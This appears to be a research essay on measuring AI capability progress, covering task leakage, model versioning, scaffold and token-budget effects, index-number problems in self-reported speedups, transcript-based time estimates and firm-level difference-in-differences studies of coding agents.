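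Testing a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to that developer. Zhang and colleagues thought companies probably didn't train on such data, but kept back a few extra problems in case they did. For published tasks, *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) combines regular new versions with canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help reveal whether someone has collected the tasks for training. It acknowledges that these measures reduce exposure but don't end it.

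Some practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that shared task libraries would bring "huge economies of scale", but a task leaks faster when ten teams use it than when one team keeps it to itself.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that keeping test data private made no clear difference to whether a benchmark became saturated, meaning that it no longer separated models well. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined were saturated, though those curated by experts were less prone to saturation.

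### Improvement that hidden tasks can't remove

A model may never have seen a hidden task but still have practised on thousands like it. SWE-rebench provides over 21,000 tasks for training coding agents, made by the same process as its benchmark. A model trained on them might do equally well on old and fresh tasks of this kind, yet improve much less at other programming work. To detect this, researchers also need hidden tasks of a different kind.

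People also get better at using AI on work they have never seen, so their scores on sealed tasks can rise even if nobody has remembered a task or heard how to solve it. Keeping tasks secret can't separate this general skill from an improvement in the model, so some participants in each wave still have to use the old model, as in the live trials.

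## Fixing the model version, the software around it and the budget

Even when AI works on a task alone, a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model. Engineers add the lessons people have learned about using AI to scaffolds, default prompts and products such as Claude Code. Suppose programmers discover that an agent makes fewer mistakes if it runs the tests after every edit. At first they have to ask for this each time. Once an engineer adds the instruction to the scaffold, every model run in it does better, and users no longer have to ask. To measure the capability trend, researchers therefore have to control the model version, the scaffold and the budget separately.

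### Models that change without notice

Researchers usually reach a model through a company's service, and the company can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters during a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that when their team began designing a cybersecurity experiment, public models could run code and install Python tools. Later, what was supposedly the same model refused more often, and the practitioner's team could no longer get the earlier snapshot. Paskov and colleagues describe nine challenges in their interview study and class only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in other trials.

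Whether an unannounced model update biases a result depends on which participants it reaches. Suppose a trial compares people with and without AI over the same two months, and AI adds 10 points before an update and 4 points after it. If half the sessions take place before the update and half after, the trial estimates 7 points. That is the correct average for the period, although neither version of the model has that effect. But if the trial also compares trained users with untrained ones, and most of the trained users finish before the update, the benefit of using the better, earlier version will look like an effect of training.

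In a series, an update can bias the trend even if it reaches everyone at once. In the earlier example of a two-wave live trial, scores with Model B rose from 52 to 58, and the researchers attributed those 6 points to human practice. If the company had improved B by 4 points without renaming it, only 2 points would have come from practice, and AI progress would account for 19 of the total rise of 21 points, not 15.

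The practitioners suggested that companies provide:

- explicit version identifiers, for the system's configuration as well as the model
- a guarantee that the version will stay fixed for the length of a study
- access to snapshots through a secure research environment, if the company doesn't want to release them publicly.

Researchers can use an identifier to tell that something has changed, but not to recover the old version. A guarantee that covers only one study doesn't help researchers who want to rerun the model two years later, so a long-running benchmark needs stored snapshots.

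Researchers can also watch for changes themselves by asking the model the same questions every week. If the model normally answers 70% of 400 questions correctly, they would have about an 85% chance of detecting a fall to 60%. They should count refusals separately, since an update to a safety filter may change little else.

Judging from METR's recent experiments, researchers can probably rerun a model about a year after its release, but shouldn't count on two. In July 2026, METR published experiments that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. But METR could include OpenAI's o1-preview, which it evaluated in 2024, in the January 2026 version of its time horizon only because it had run the model on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew it. It is safest to make the comparison as soon as a successor appears, and to include at least one model with downloadable weights, which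 researchers can store themselves.

### How much difference a scaffold makes

METR's o1-preview evaluation shows how much a new model's score can depend on its scaffold. At first the model did far worse than the older GPT-4o. After four days of work on the scaffold, it matched the best public model METR had tested, and METR still could not confidently put an upper limit on its capabilities. If METR had stopped after the first attempt, its series would have shown a decline.

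METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, which METR originally developed for o1-preview, an advisor plans each step, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals. In February, METR (2026) compared these with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which have much more elaborate instructions and which each company has optimised for its own models.

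| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | How often the company's scaffold came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

The percentages in the last column come from resampling the results many times and recalculating both time horizons. A figure of 50% means that the data favour neither scaffold. Neither difference was statistically significant. The percentages don't show how large a difference might be, and the horizon estimates were imprecise. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on this task suite ran from under 3 hours to over 12, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

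The company scaffolds may also do better in ordinary use than they did here, because their makers expect a person to check in from time to time, while METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond. METR also raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in case it needed more, but the preliminary result barely changed.

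On other benchmarks, the choice of scaffold matters far more. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of a research paper from its code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The measured progress from one Claude model to the next also depended on the scaffold:

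| Scaffold | Opus 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1 | 100 | 17.9 |
| Claude Code | 89.7 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| OpenCode | 82.1 | 82.1 | 0 |

One task is worth 2.6 points, so the gain in Claude Code is a single task. The two models also had different reasoning settings in Claude Code and OpenCode, which may explain part of the pattern. Still, someone with results from only one row could have reported either rapid progress or none, depending on the row.

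Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that the scaffold (or harness) often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points in a standard scaffold, while moving Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. They limit the claim to long tasks and to models of similar capability. Models released two years apart differ much more than leading models of the same period do, so the scaffold will usually explain less of the variation in scores in a long series.

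### A standard scaffold and the best available one

Researchers can run two series together. In one, they test every model in the same frozen scaffold. In the other, they test each model in the best scaffold available at the time. These scores are invented:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scaffold, frozen in 2024 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Best scaffold available | 40 | 56 | 74 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 16 |

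The standard series rises by 18 points because of the models alone. The best-scaffold series rises by 34 and is a better guide to what people can get AI to do in 2026. The 16-point difference is an estimate of how much two years of work on scaffolds adds to the 2026 model's score.

Some of those 16 points may come from the old scaffold holding the new model back, rather than from better ideas about using AI. Suppose that models in 2024 lost track of long projects, so engineers wrote a scaffold that splits each task into small steps and passes only a short summary from one step to the next. A 2026 model that could keep track of the whole project would still have to work from the summaries, so the standard series would understate AI progress. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described this problem with rules and workflows written for weaker models, which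 were sometimes hard to remove.

GPT-5.4's poor result in CORE-Agent seems to reflect a similar handicap. But Opus 4.6 solved every task in that scaffold, so a scaffold can suit one new model and not another. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Using a single standard scaffold can therefore change the ranking of companies as well as the trend.

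A very simple standard scaffold should age better because it contains fewer workarounds. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested models in mini-SWE-agent, where the model issues one command at a time, and in the companies' own scaffolds. Models did notably better in the companies' scaffolds, where they made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls and could delegate work to other agents. A minimal scaffold leaves out that help for every model. If the minimal scaffold eventually becomes unusable, researchers should run several models in both it and its replacement before switching, as they would with a new version of a task set.

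As models improve, they may become less sensitive to the scaffold, which would narrow the difference between the series. The evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Higher-scoring models varied less between scaffolds under a lenient pass mark (a correlation of −0.73), but this relationship disappeared when only full marks counted as success (+0.16).

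The best-scaffold series needs its own rules because its results depend on how much effort researchers put into finding the best scaffold. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon work. If researchers spend three weeks on the newest model and a day on each of the others, the newest will have an unfair advantage. They should set the same limit on tuning time for each model. They should also choose the scaffold on practice tasks and score it on held-out ones, because the best score on the practice tasks will be partly due to luck.

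Even with equal tuning time, engineers may get more done in a week in 2026 than they did in 2024. Automated tuning could avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that revised the scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 69.7% to 77.0%. If researchers froze such a system and gave it the same budget for every model, each model would get a scaffold that suited it, and changes in engineers' skill would not affect the tuning. The tuning system would depend on a model too, so researchers would also have to keep a snapshot of that model.

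### Scores as curves over spending

A model can also score higher because researchers let it work for longer or try more often. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a survey of measures by Tom Cunningham at METR (2026), treats an agent's score as a curve s(x), where x is what the agent spends in money, time or tokens. In this invented example, the figures are scores out of 100:

| Spending per task | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
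|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| New model | 30 | 40 | 58 | 70 |

When both models have the same budget, the new model leads by 10 points at $10 and by 34 points at $1,000. If researchers tested the old model with $10 and the new one with $100, they would report a gain of 28 points. Raising the old model's budget to $100 would have added 5 points, and the other 23 are the new model's advantage at that budget. As with prompts, the split depends on which change is counted first. Counting the change of model before the larger budget attributes 10 points to the model and 18 to the budget.

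Researchers can instead fix the score and compare costs. A score of 30 costs $10 with the old model and $1 with the new one, so that level of performance has become ten times cheaper. But the old model doesn't reach 58 at any budget in the table. Cunningham notes that new models often reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any price, and a cost ratio can't measure that kind of progress.

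A curve of human scores against working time can convert a model's score into hours of human work. If people working without AI reach 35 points in 3 hours and 58 points in 20 hours, then $100 buys the equivalent of 3 human hours with the old model and 20 with the new one. At $150 an hour, those 20 hours cost $3,000, so a person costs 30 times as much as the new model at that score. Unlike METR's expenditure horizon, this ratio still works once agents beat people at every level of spending. Any errors in the human baseline affect both measures.

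The budget can change how fast progress appears. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks with different token limits. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9. Long tasks need the most tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first and hides progress by models that could have finished them.

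A larger token budget helps more in some subjects than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of Claude and GPT models the same scaffold and large budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, though they used only 12 of its problems. Raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro. The two oldest models stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones did. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same budgets, across a wide range of budgets.

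They also found that scores depend on the rules for retrying. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they were not. Two tests with the same token limit can therefore give very different scores, so a series also has to keep the number of attempts and the feedback constant.

A token limit can also miss most of the cost. In July, METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A curve that plots the best result so far against spending can also rise by luck alone. When METR retested the agents' final programs, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements.

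Whether to compare models at equal cost or equal tokens depends on the question. If a company halves its prices, $10 buys twice as many tokens, so scores at equal cost may rise. That is real progress for customers, even though the model is unchanged. Comparing at equal tokens removes this effect, though a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model.

Toby Ord has suggested that part of the growth in METR's time horizons may come from rising spending on computing. Spending probably doesn't explain all of the growth in time horizons in general, because AISI found that they doubled every 4.7 months on its cybersecurity tasks even with the limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens. Setting the same maximum for two models also doesn't ensure that both use it. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that on one benchmark with a ten-hour limit, several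 agents stopped after two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher.

### Rerunning old models with new scaffolds

Running an old model with new tools can show whether an anchor task has become easier. It is also the most direct way to find out what newer scaffolds contribute to a whole series. Existing records rarely allow this comparison. *CurveShift* (2026) points out that in METR's data, models released since reasoning models arrived have almost never run in scaffolds from before then. Because models and scaffolds changed together, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

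In the two-series example, the missing result is the 2024 model's score in the 2026 scaffold. Suppose it is 45:

| | 2024 scaffold | 2026 scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 40 | 45 |
| 2026 model | 58 | 74 |

The new scaffold adds only 5 points to the old model's score but 16 to the new one's. Most of its benefit therefore depends on abilities the old model lacked, or on removing restrictions that held back only the new model. If the old model had scored 56, the scaffold would have helped both models equally, which would suggest that it contains generally useful know-how. Unlike a replay of human prompts, this test lets the agent respond to each new result.

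With more models and scaffolds, researchers can summarise such a table with the equation

y = μ + α + β + γ.

Here y is the average score of one model in one scaffold, μ is the average of the whole table, α is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, β is the same for the scaffold, and γ is the remaining difference, which arises when the scaffold suits that model unusually well or badly. *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds up the squares of these terms and defines the scaffold's share as the fraction of the total variation that comes from β and γ. Ignoring variation between repeated runs, that share is 20% in the table above. It would be larger if the two models were closer in ability, so it isn't a fixed property of scaffolds.

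METR's move from its Vivaria software to Inspect is the closest thing to a real test of this kind. Besides the three models described earlier, METR ran two newer ones on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. Progress from GPT-4o to Sonnet 4.5 was 13-fold with Vivaria and 27-fold with Inspect, a difference of about one doubling. Progress from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 was 31-fold and 45-fold. The confidence intervals are wide, and Sonnet 4.5's own change was not statistically significant, but the comparison shows that a modest change in software can noticeably alter a trend.

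Even an old model's score can vary widely with the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved between 40% and 67% of the same customer-service tasks across four scaffolds. There were only 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the range amounts to four tasks. GPT-4o solved one fewer task than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the scaffold where GPT-4o did best, and two fewer in the scaffold where both models did worst.

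Reruns cost much less than live trials, but some combinations of model and scaffold (the software that lets models use tools) won't work. For example, METR would have needed to make major changes to the scaffold before it could run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new suite. Adapting a new scaffold for an old model is also fresh tuning, so researchers should record the changes and, if possible, test the adapted scaffold on the new model too.

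Companies also train models to do what scaffolds once made them do. People used to tell models to reason step by step, and developers built that instruction into their software. Reasoning models now do this without the instruction. In a series with a standard scaffold, the change counts as an improvement in the model. This is correct because the ability now comes with the model, even though the idea began as a way people used models.

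## Surveys and usage records when people change their tasks

Surveys and usage records cover the work people choose for themselves, rather than tasks researchers choose when they rerun models, and they don't require anyone to give up AI. But people do more of the kinds of work that AI speeds up, so the time it saves on their current tasks overstates how much more valuable their work has become. The time saved can also keep rising after the AI has stopped improving, as people shift towards the tasks where it helps most.

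### One speedup, two sets of tasks

Economists who measure inflation have a similar problem. When one food gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so the measured change in the cost of living depends on whether statisticians price last year's shopping or this year's. METR (2026) applies the idea to an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code) each take an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so completes four documents and eight pull requests.

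| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33 |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1.50 |

The 1.33 is how much faster the engineer could now do their old work. The 1.50 is how much longer their current work would take without AI. If t₀ and t₁ are the times per task without and with AI, and x₀ and x₁ are the numbers of each task before and after, then

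speedup on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀

speedup on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁.

The gain in value lies between the two. With AI, the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of the old work in a day, so if they choose a different mix, the new mix must be worth at least that much. Without AI, they could have done two thirds of today's work in a day but preferred the old mix, so today's work is worth at most 1.5 times as much. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift*, assuming that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much AI helps them and divide their time accordingly.

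As AI improves, the gap widens between the speedup on the tasks people did before AI (old tasks) and the speedup on the tasks they do with it (new tasks). In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. The speedup is 1.67 on old tasks and 3.00 on new ones, and value rises by a factor of 2.24.

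Suppose this engineer takes a year to change habits. In the first month, they still do documents and pull requests in the old proportions, and the same work would take 1.67 times as long without AI. A year later, they have moved to the new mix, and the factor is 3.00. Anyone who recorded only the time saved on current tasks would report that the speedup had nearly doubled, although the AI was the same. The value of the engineer's work rose by much less, and only because they changed how they divided their time.

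Researchers who want to measure the capability trend should therefore keep the task weights fixed, as they would keep a task set frozen. Old weights leave out tasks that became worth doing only because of AI, so it helps to publish the speedup with new weights too. Economists often combine two such figures by taking the square root of their product. This gives the exact gain in value in both of METR's examples, but it is generally an approximation.

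### Work that nobody would have done before

New weights mislead most when people take up tasks they would never have done by hand, which METR calls Cadillac tasks. *Formal Uplift* reports that one of its two authors began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app took minutes and might once have taken months, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they were not worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for such tasks the time saved can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

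Old weights can also mislead. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Weighting by old spending would suggest that people who bought no gold before gain nothing. If they now spend 1% of their income on gold, weighting by new spending would suggest that their income has in effect doubled, since the same gold would once have cost them a year's pay. The true gain depends on how readily people substitute gold for other materials.

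Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is high when one kind of work easily replaces another. If AI makes a person k times as fast at work that used to take a share s of their time, their total output is multiplied by

(1 − s + s·k^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1)).

Researchers can infer ε from changes in how people spend their time. Suppose AI makes someone five times as fast at work that used to take 10% of their time. The shares in the first column follow from Cunningham's equations.

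| Share of time on that work after AI | ε | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 17.5% |
| 36% | 2 | 40% |

Some people spend less time on the work because they finish it sooner, while others spend much more because it can replace other things they did. A survey that covers only the present can't distinguish these cases. If the 10% is the share after AI instead of before, the gains for ε = 0 and ε = 2 swap. The calculation also assumes that people spend their time sensibly and that ε stays the same as AI gets faster.

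Even old task weights don't help if the speedups are measured on new tasks. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They combined the share of work in which people regularly use Claude, about 11% by wages, with an 80% time saving in Claude conversations. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high because, within a category such as translation, people bring Claude the texts on which it saves the most time, so the saving need not apply to the rest of the category.

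### METR's survey of value and speed

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. To measure speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would take without AI. It asked about value in three ways, including how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Speed and value can differ because a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days of work without adding much to the project.

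The median answer for speed was 3x. The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. For one of these questions, respondents also estimated the past and the future:

| | March 2025 | March 2026 | March 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gain in value from AI | 1.3x | 2x | 2.5x |

Speed came out above value, as the index-number argument predicts. The same people gave the answers for all three dates in spring 2026, so the 2025 figure is a memory and may depend on how much better they feel AI is now. Respondents had used AI agents for coding for an average of seven months, so many had started between March 2025 and March 2026. The rise from 1.3x to 2x therefore combines better models with new work strategies.

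People are also poor judges of what AI does for them. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial, for example, wrongly thought it had sped them up. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one case, and even there it suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

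People may also overestimate AI's time savings more as they use it more, which would make self-reported gains rise faster than real ones. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people simple tasks such as arithmetic and naming Olympic medallists. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. In another experiment, participants randomly assigned to use AI for their first two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it. The first group also overestimated AI's speed more. The tasks took under five minutes and the effect lasted at least one session, so this is only weak evidence about professionals over several years.

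METR wants to survey the same people again, so that it can use answers given at the time instead of relying on memory. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge the value of work less generously than those who did it. Cunningham proposes testing task choice directly by asking people which tasks they would do with and without AI. Another test he proposes is to add a few minutes' delay to each task and see which ones people drop.

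### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Transcripts show what people did with AI, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember. Amy Deng of METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, she divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it.

Deng estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, with each period counted once even if they were running several agents. For the time without AI, GPT-5 read a shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the successful parts of the work. It was told to ignore failed requests, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people.

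Deng calls this a soft upper bound on how much more productive they were, for several reasons:

- Some of the work was of low value. In a check of eight pull requests from one person, 3.5 were work that they would not have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If such work were worth nothing, a measured saving of 5x would be a gain of only about 2.7x.
- People use Claude Code where they expect it to help. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster for the rest is 2.5 times as productive overall.
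- METR's staff know their own projects, so they would have needed less time by hand than the generic engineer GPT-5 had in mind.
- GPT-5 tended to count work as successful if the user left without complaining, and it missed cases where a later session undid the work.

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and more often too high than too low. When several staff members estimated their own time savings at the end of a day, every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts. That figure is a soft upper bound because it covers only Claude Code, so someone who saved even more time with AI on other work could exceed it.

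The person with the largest savings also ran the most agents at once, 2.3 on average, not counting the helpers those agents started. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. With seven people, this doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings. But if running more agents does increase savings, repeating the study in a year could show larger savings just because more people were running several agents at once. Researchers would need to report savings by number of agents and type of task, and rescore some old transcripts to check that the judge model's estimates had not drifted.

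### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Records of output don't rely on people's estimates of time, but the value of what they count can change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the work would not otherwise have happened, such as 800 fixes that one engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

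Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e²*, argues that the figure nevertheless implies that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. In the simplest version of the argument, a researcher's output is

(code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time they spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, output rises by M^β. With β at one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

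This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa's main point is that other values hardly change the answer. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. They can then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, which also freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a speedup of about five is enough. The implied gain is 2.75x in the first situation (ε = 0.5) and 2.91x in the other (ε = 2). The effect of a small change in ε is proportional to

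−ln M + (ln M)²/2,

which is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.4, very close to 8.

The result is less sensitive to ε than one might expect, but it remains sensitive to β and to how much of the new code is as useful as the old. The formula M^β gives these gains:

| Share of time spent coding before AI | All the extra code counts (8x) | Half the code counts (4x) | Under a third counts (2.5x) |
|---|---|---|---|
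| 30% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. If researchers spent less than a third of their time coding, the gain is below 2x even if every line is counted in full. The 2.5x column is close to the view of Nate Rush, also at METR, who suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same function and that about half the code might have very little value.

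In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, which is some evidence that AI makes code wordier. Kwa replies that most of Anthropic's increase came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. This is a good answer to the concern that code became longer, but not to the concern that it became less valuable, because people would be expected to take on more marginal projects just as coding became very easy.

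Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The question was about old tasks, so an accurate answer would be a lower bound on the gain in value. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks instead, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. A gain above 2x is plausible, but the amount of code alone doesn't establish it or show how much came from better models and how much from engineers learning to direct and review agents.

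### Date, first use and experience

Usage records that follow people over time seem to offer a way to separate learning from AI progress, by comparing users with different amounts of experience. The difficulty is that

date = date of first use + length of experience.

Suppose that researchers explain a success rate with the equation

success = A + a·p + b·c + k·e,

where p is the calendar date, c is the date someone first used AI and e is their experience, all in years. The coefficient a includes whatever changes for everyone at once, such as new models. The coefficient b describes how later newcomers differ from earlier ones, and k is what people learn in a year. Because p − c − e is always zero, researchers can add any number to a and subtract it from both b and k without changing a single prediction.

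In this invented example, the figures are percentages of successful sessions:

| Year of first use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 50 | 56 | 62 |
| 2025 | | 54 | 60 |
| 2026 | | | 58 |

Each row below explains the whole table perfectly, in points per year:

| | Change over time for everyone (a) | Later newcomers (b) | Experience (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves and people learn | +4 | 0 | +2 |
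| Only people improve | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| Only AI improves | +6 | −2 | 0 |

In the middle row, newcomers do better each year because they have already picked up good habits from colleagues or other AI products. In the last row, they do worse because AI is reaching less technical people. More data of the same kind would not help to choose between the rows.

Researchers can narrow the possible values of a by making assumptions from outside the data. If experience never makes people worse, a is at most 6. If later newcomers are no better than earlier ones, a is at least 4. Researchers can also learn from bends in the trend. If every group of users improves quickly for six months and then more slowly, whatever year they started, the bend probably comes from learning. The straight part of the learning curve still can't be separated from the other trends.

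Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users comes from a single week in February 2026. Within that week, users with more experience had always started earlier, so the comparison measures k − b. After controls, experienced users were about 4 percentage points more successful. Learning could explain the entire difference, but if early adopters had been 3 points more successful from the start, it would explain only 1 point.

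Differences between that week and an earlier sample would partly reflect changes in the task mix. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in Claude's chat product, partly because of school holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Much of the coding moved to other Anthropic products. People also produce the same kind of output differently in different products. Anthropic (2026) reports in its June index that a typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of messages in its chat and Cowork products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. The June index also uses a new sampling method and a new classifier of outputs, so a long series would have to apply the old and new methods to the same conversations.

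The same problem is worse in small studies that survey changing groups. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed 21, 36 and 23 people at a German university in three waves over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%, and the share who followed one routine (think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT, then work on the answer) rose from 14% to 39%. People joined and left between waves, and there was no control group. The figures show that habits can change quickly, but not whether the same people changed them, or why.

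### What can break the tie

A sudden model release helps separate AI progress from changes in how people use AI, because people rarely learn much in a week. If success among both new and experienced users jumps by 4 points in the week a new model arrives, the release probably caused it. Anthropic now samples conversations every day instead of for one week per report, which makes such comparisons easier. But the jump leaves out whatever people gain later by adapting to the model. It will also understate the model's effect if people immediately try harder tasks, and overstate it if the company improved its product on the same day.

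Users who stay on an old model provide another comparison, because their experience grows while the model stays the same. If their success rises by 2 points in a year and similar users who switched improve by 6, the new model accounts for about 4 of those 6 points. However, people who stay may already have a routine that works well, or may care less about improving. Randomised comparisons of models avoid this problem.

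Staggered access comes closest to a randomised comparison in ordinary records. Some firms or users get a tool months before others, and researchers subtract the change among those still waiting from the change among those who have it:

effect = (change with the tool) − (change without it over the same months).

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as general advice about AI or seasonal changes in work, cancels out. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

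### Coding agents at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used this design on records from January 2021 to March 2026. A company that analyses engineers' work supplied about 300 million events from 718 firms, including code changes, project tracker entries and calendar appointments. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. They argue that when a firm adopted the tools depended largely on how long legal checks, security reviews and pilots took, not on how fast the firm was growing.

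| | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases from agents were statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits was. Neither tool significantly raised the number of tasks or projects that firms completed. For agents, the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether firms had moved to larger tasks, which a count of tasks would not show. They predicted how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

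Code review seems to have delayed the extra code. When developers used agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic also describes code review as a new bottleneck. A series based on lines of code would therefore have shown clear progress at these firms, while one based on completed tasks would have shown little or none.

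These results also offer a rough check on Kwa's formula. With half of all time spent coding, 30% more code should give about 14% more output (1.30^0.5), slightly above the largest increase consistent with the data. The 23% rise in pull requests gives 11%, just within that limit. The firms differ from Anthropic and adopted agents to varying degrees, so this is at most mild evidence that the formula overestimates the gain in output.

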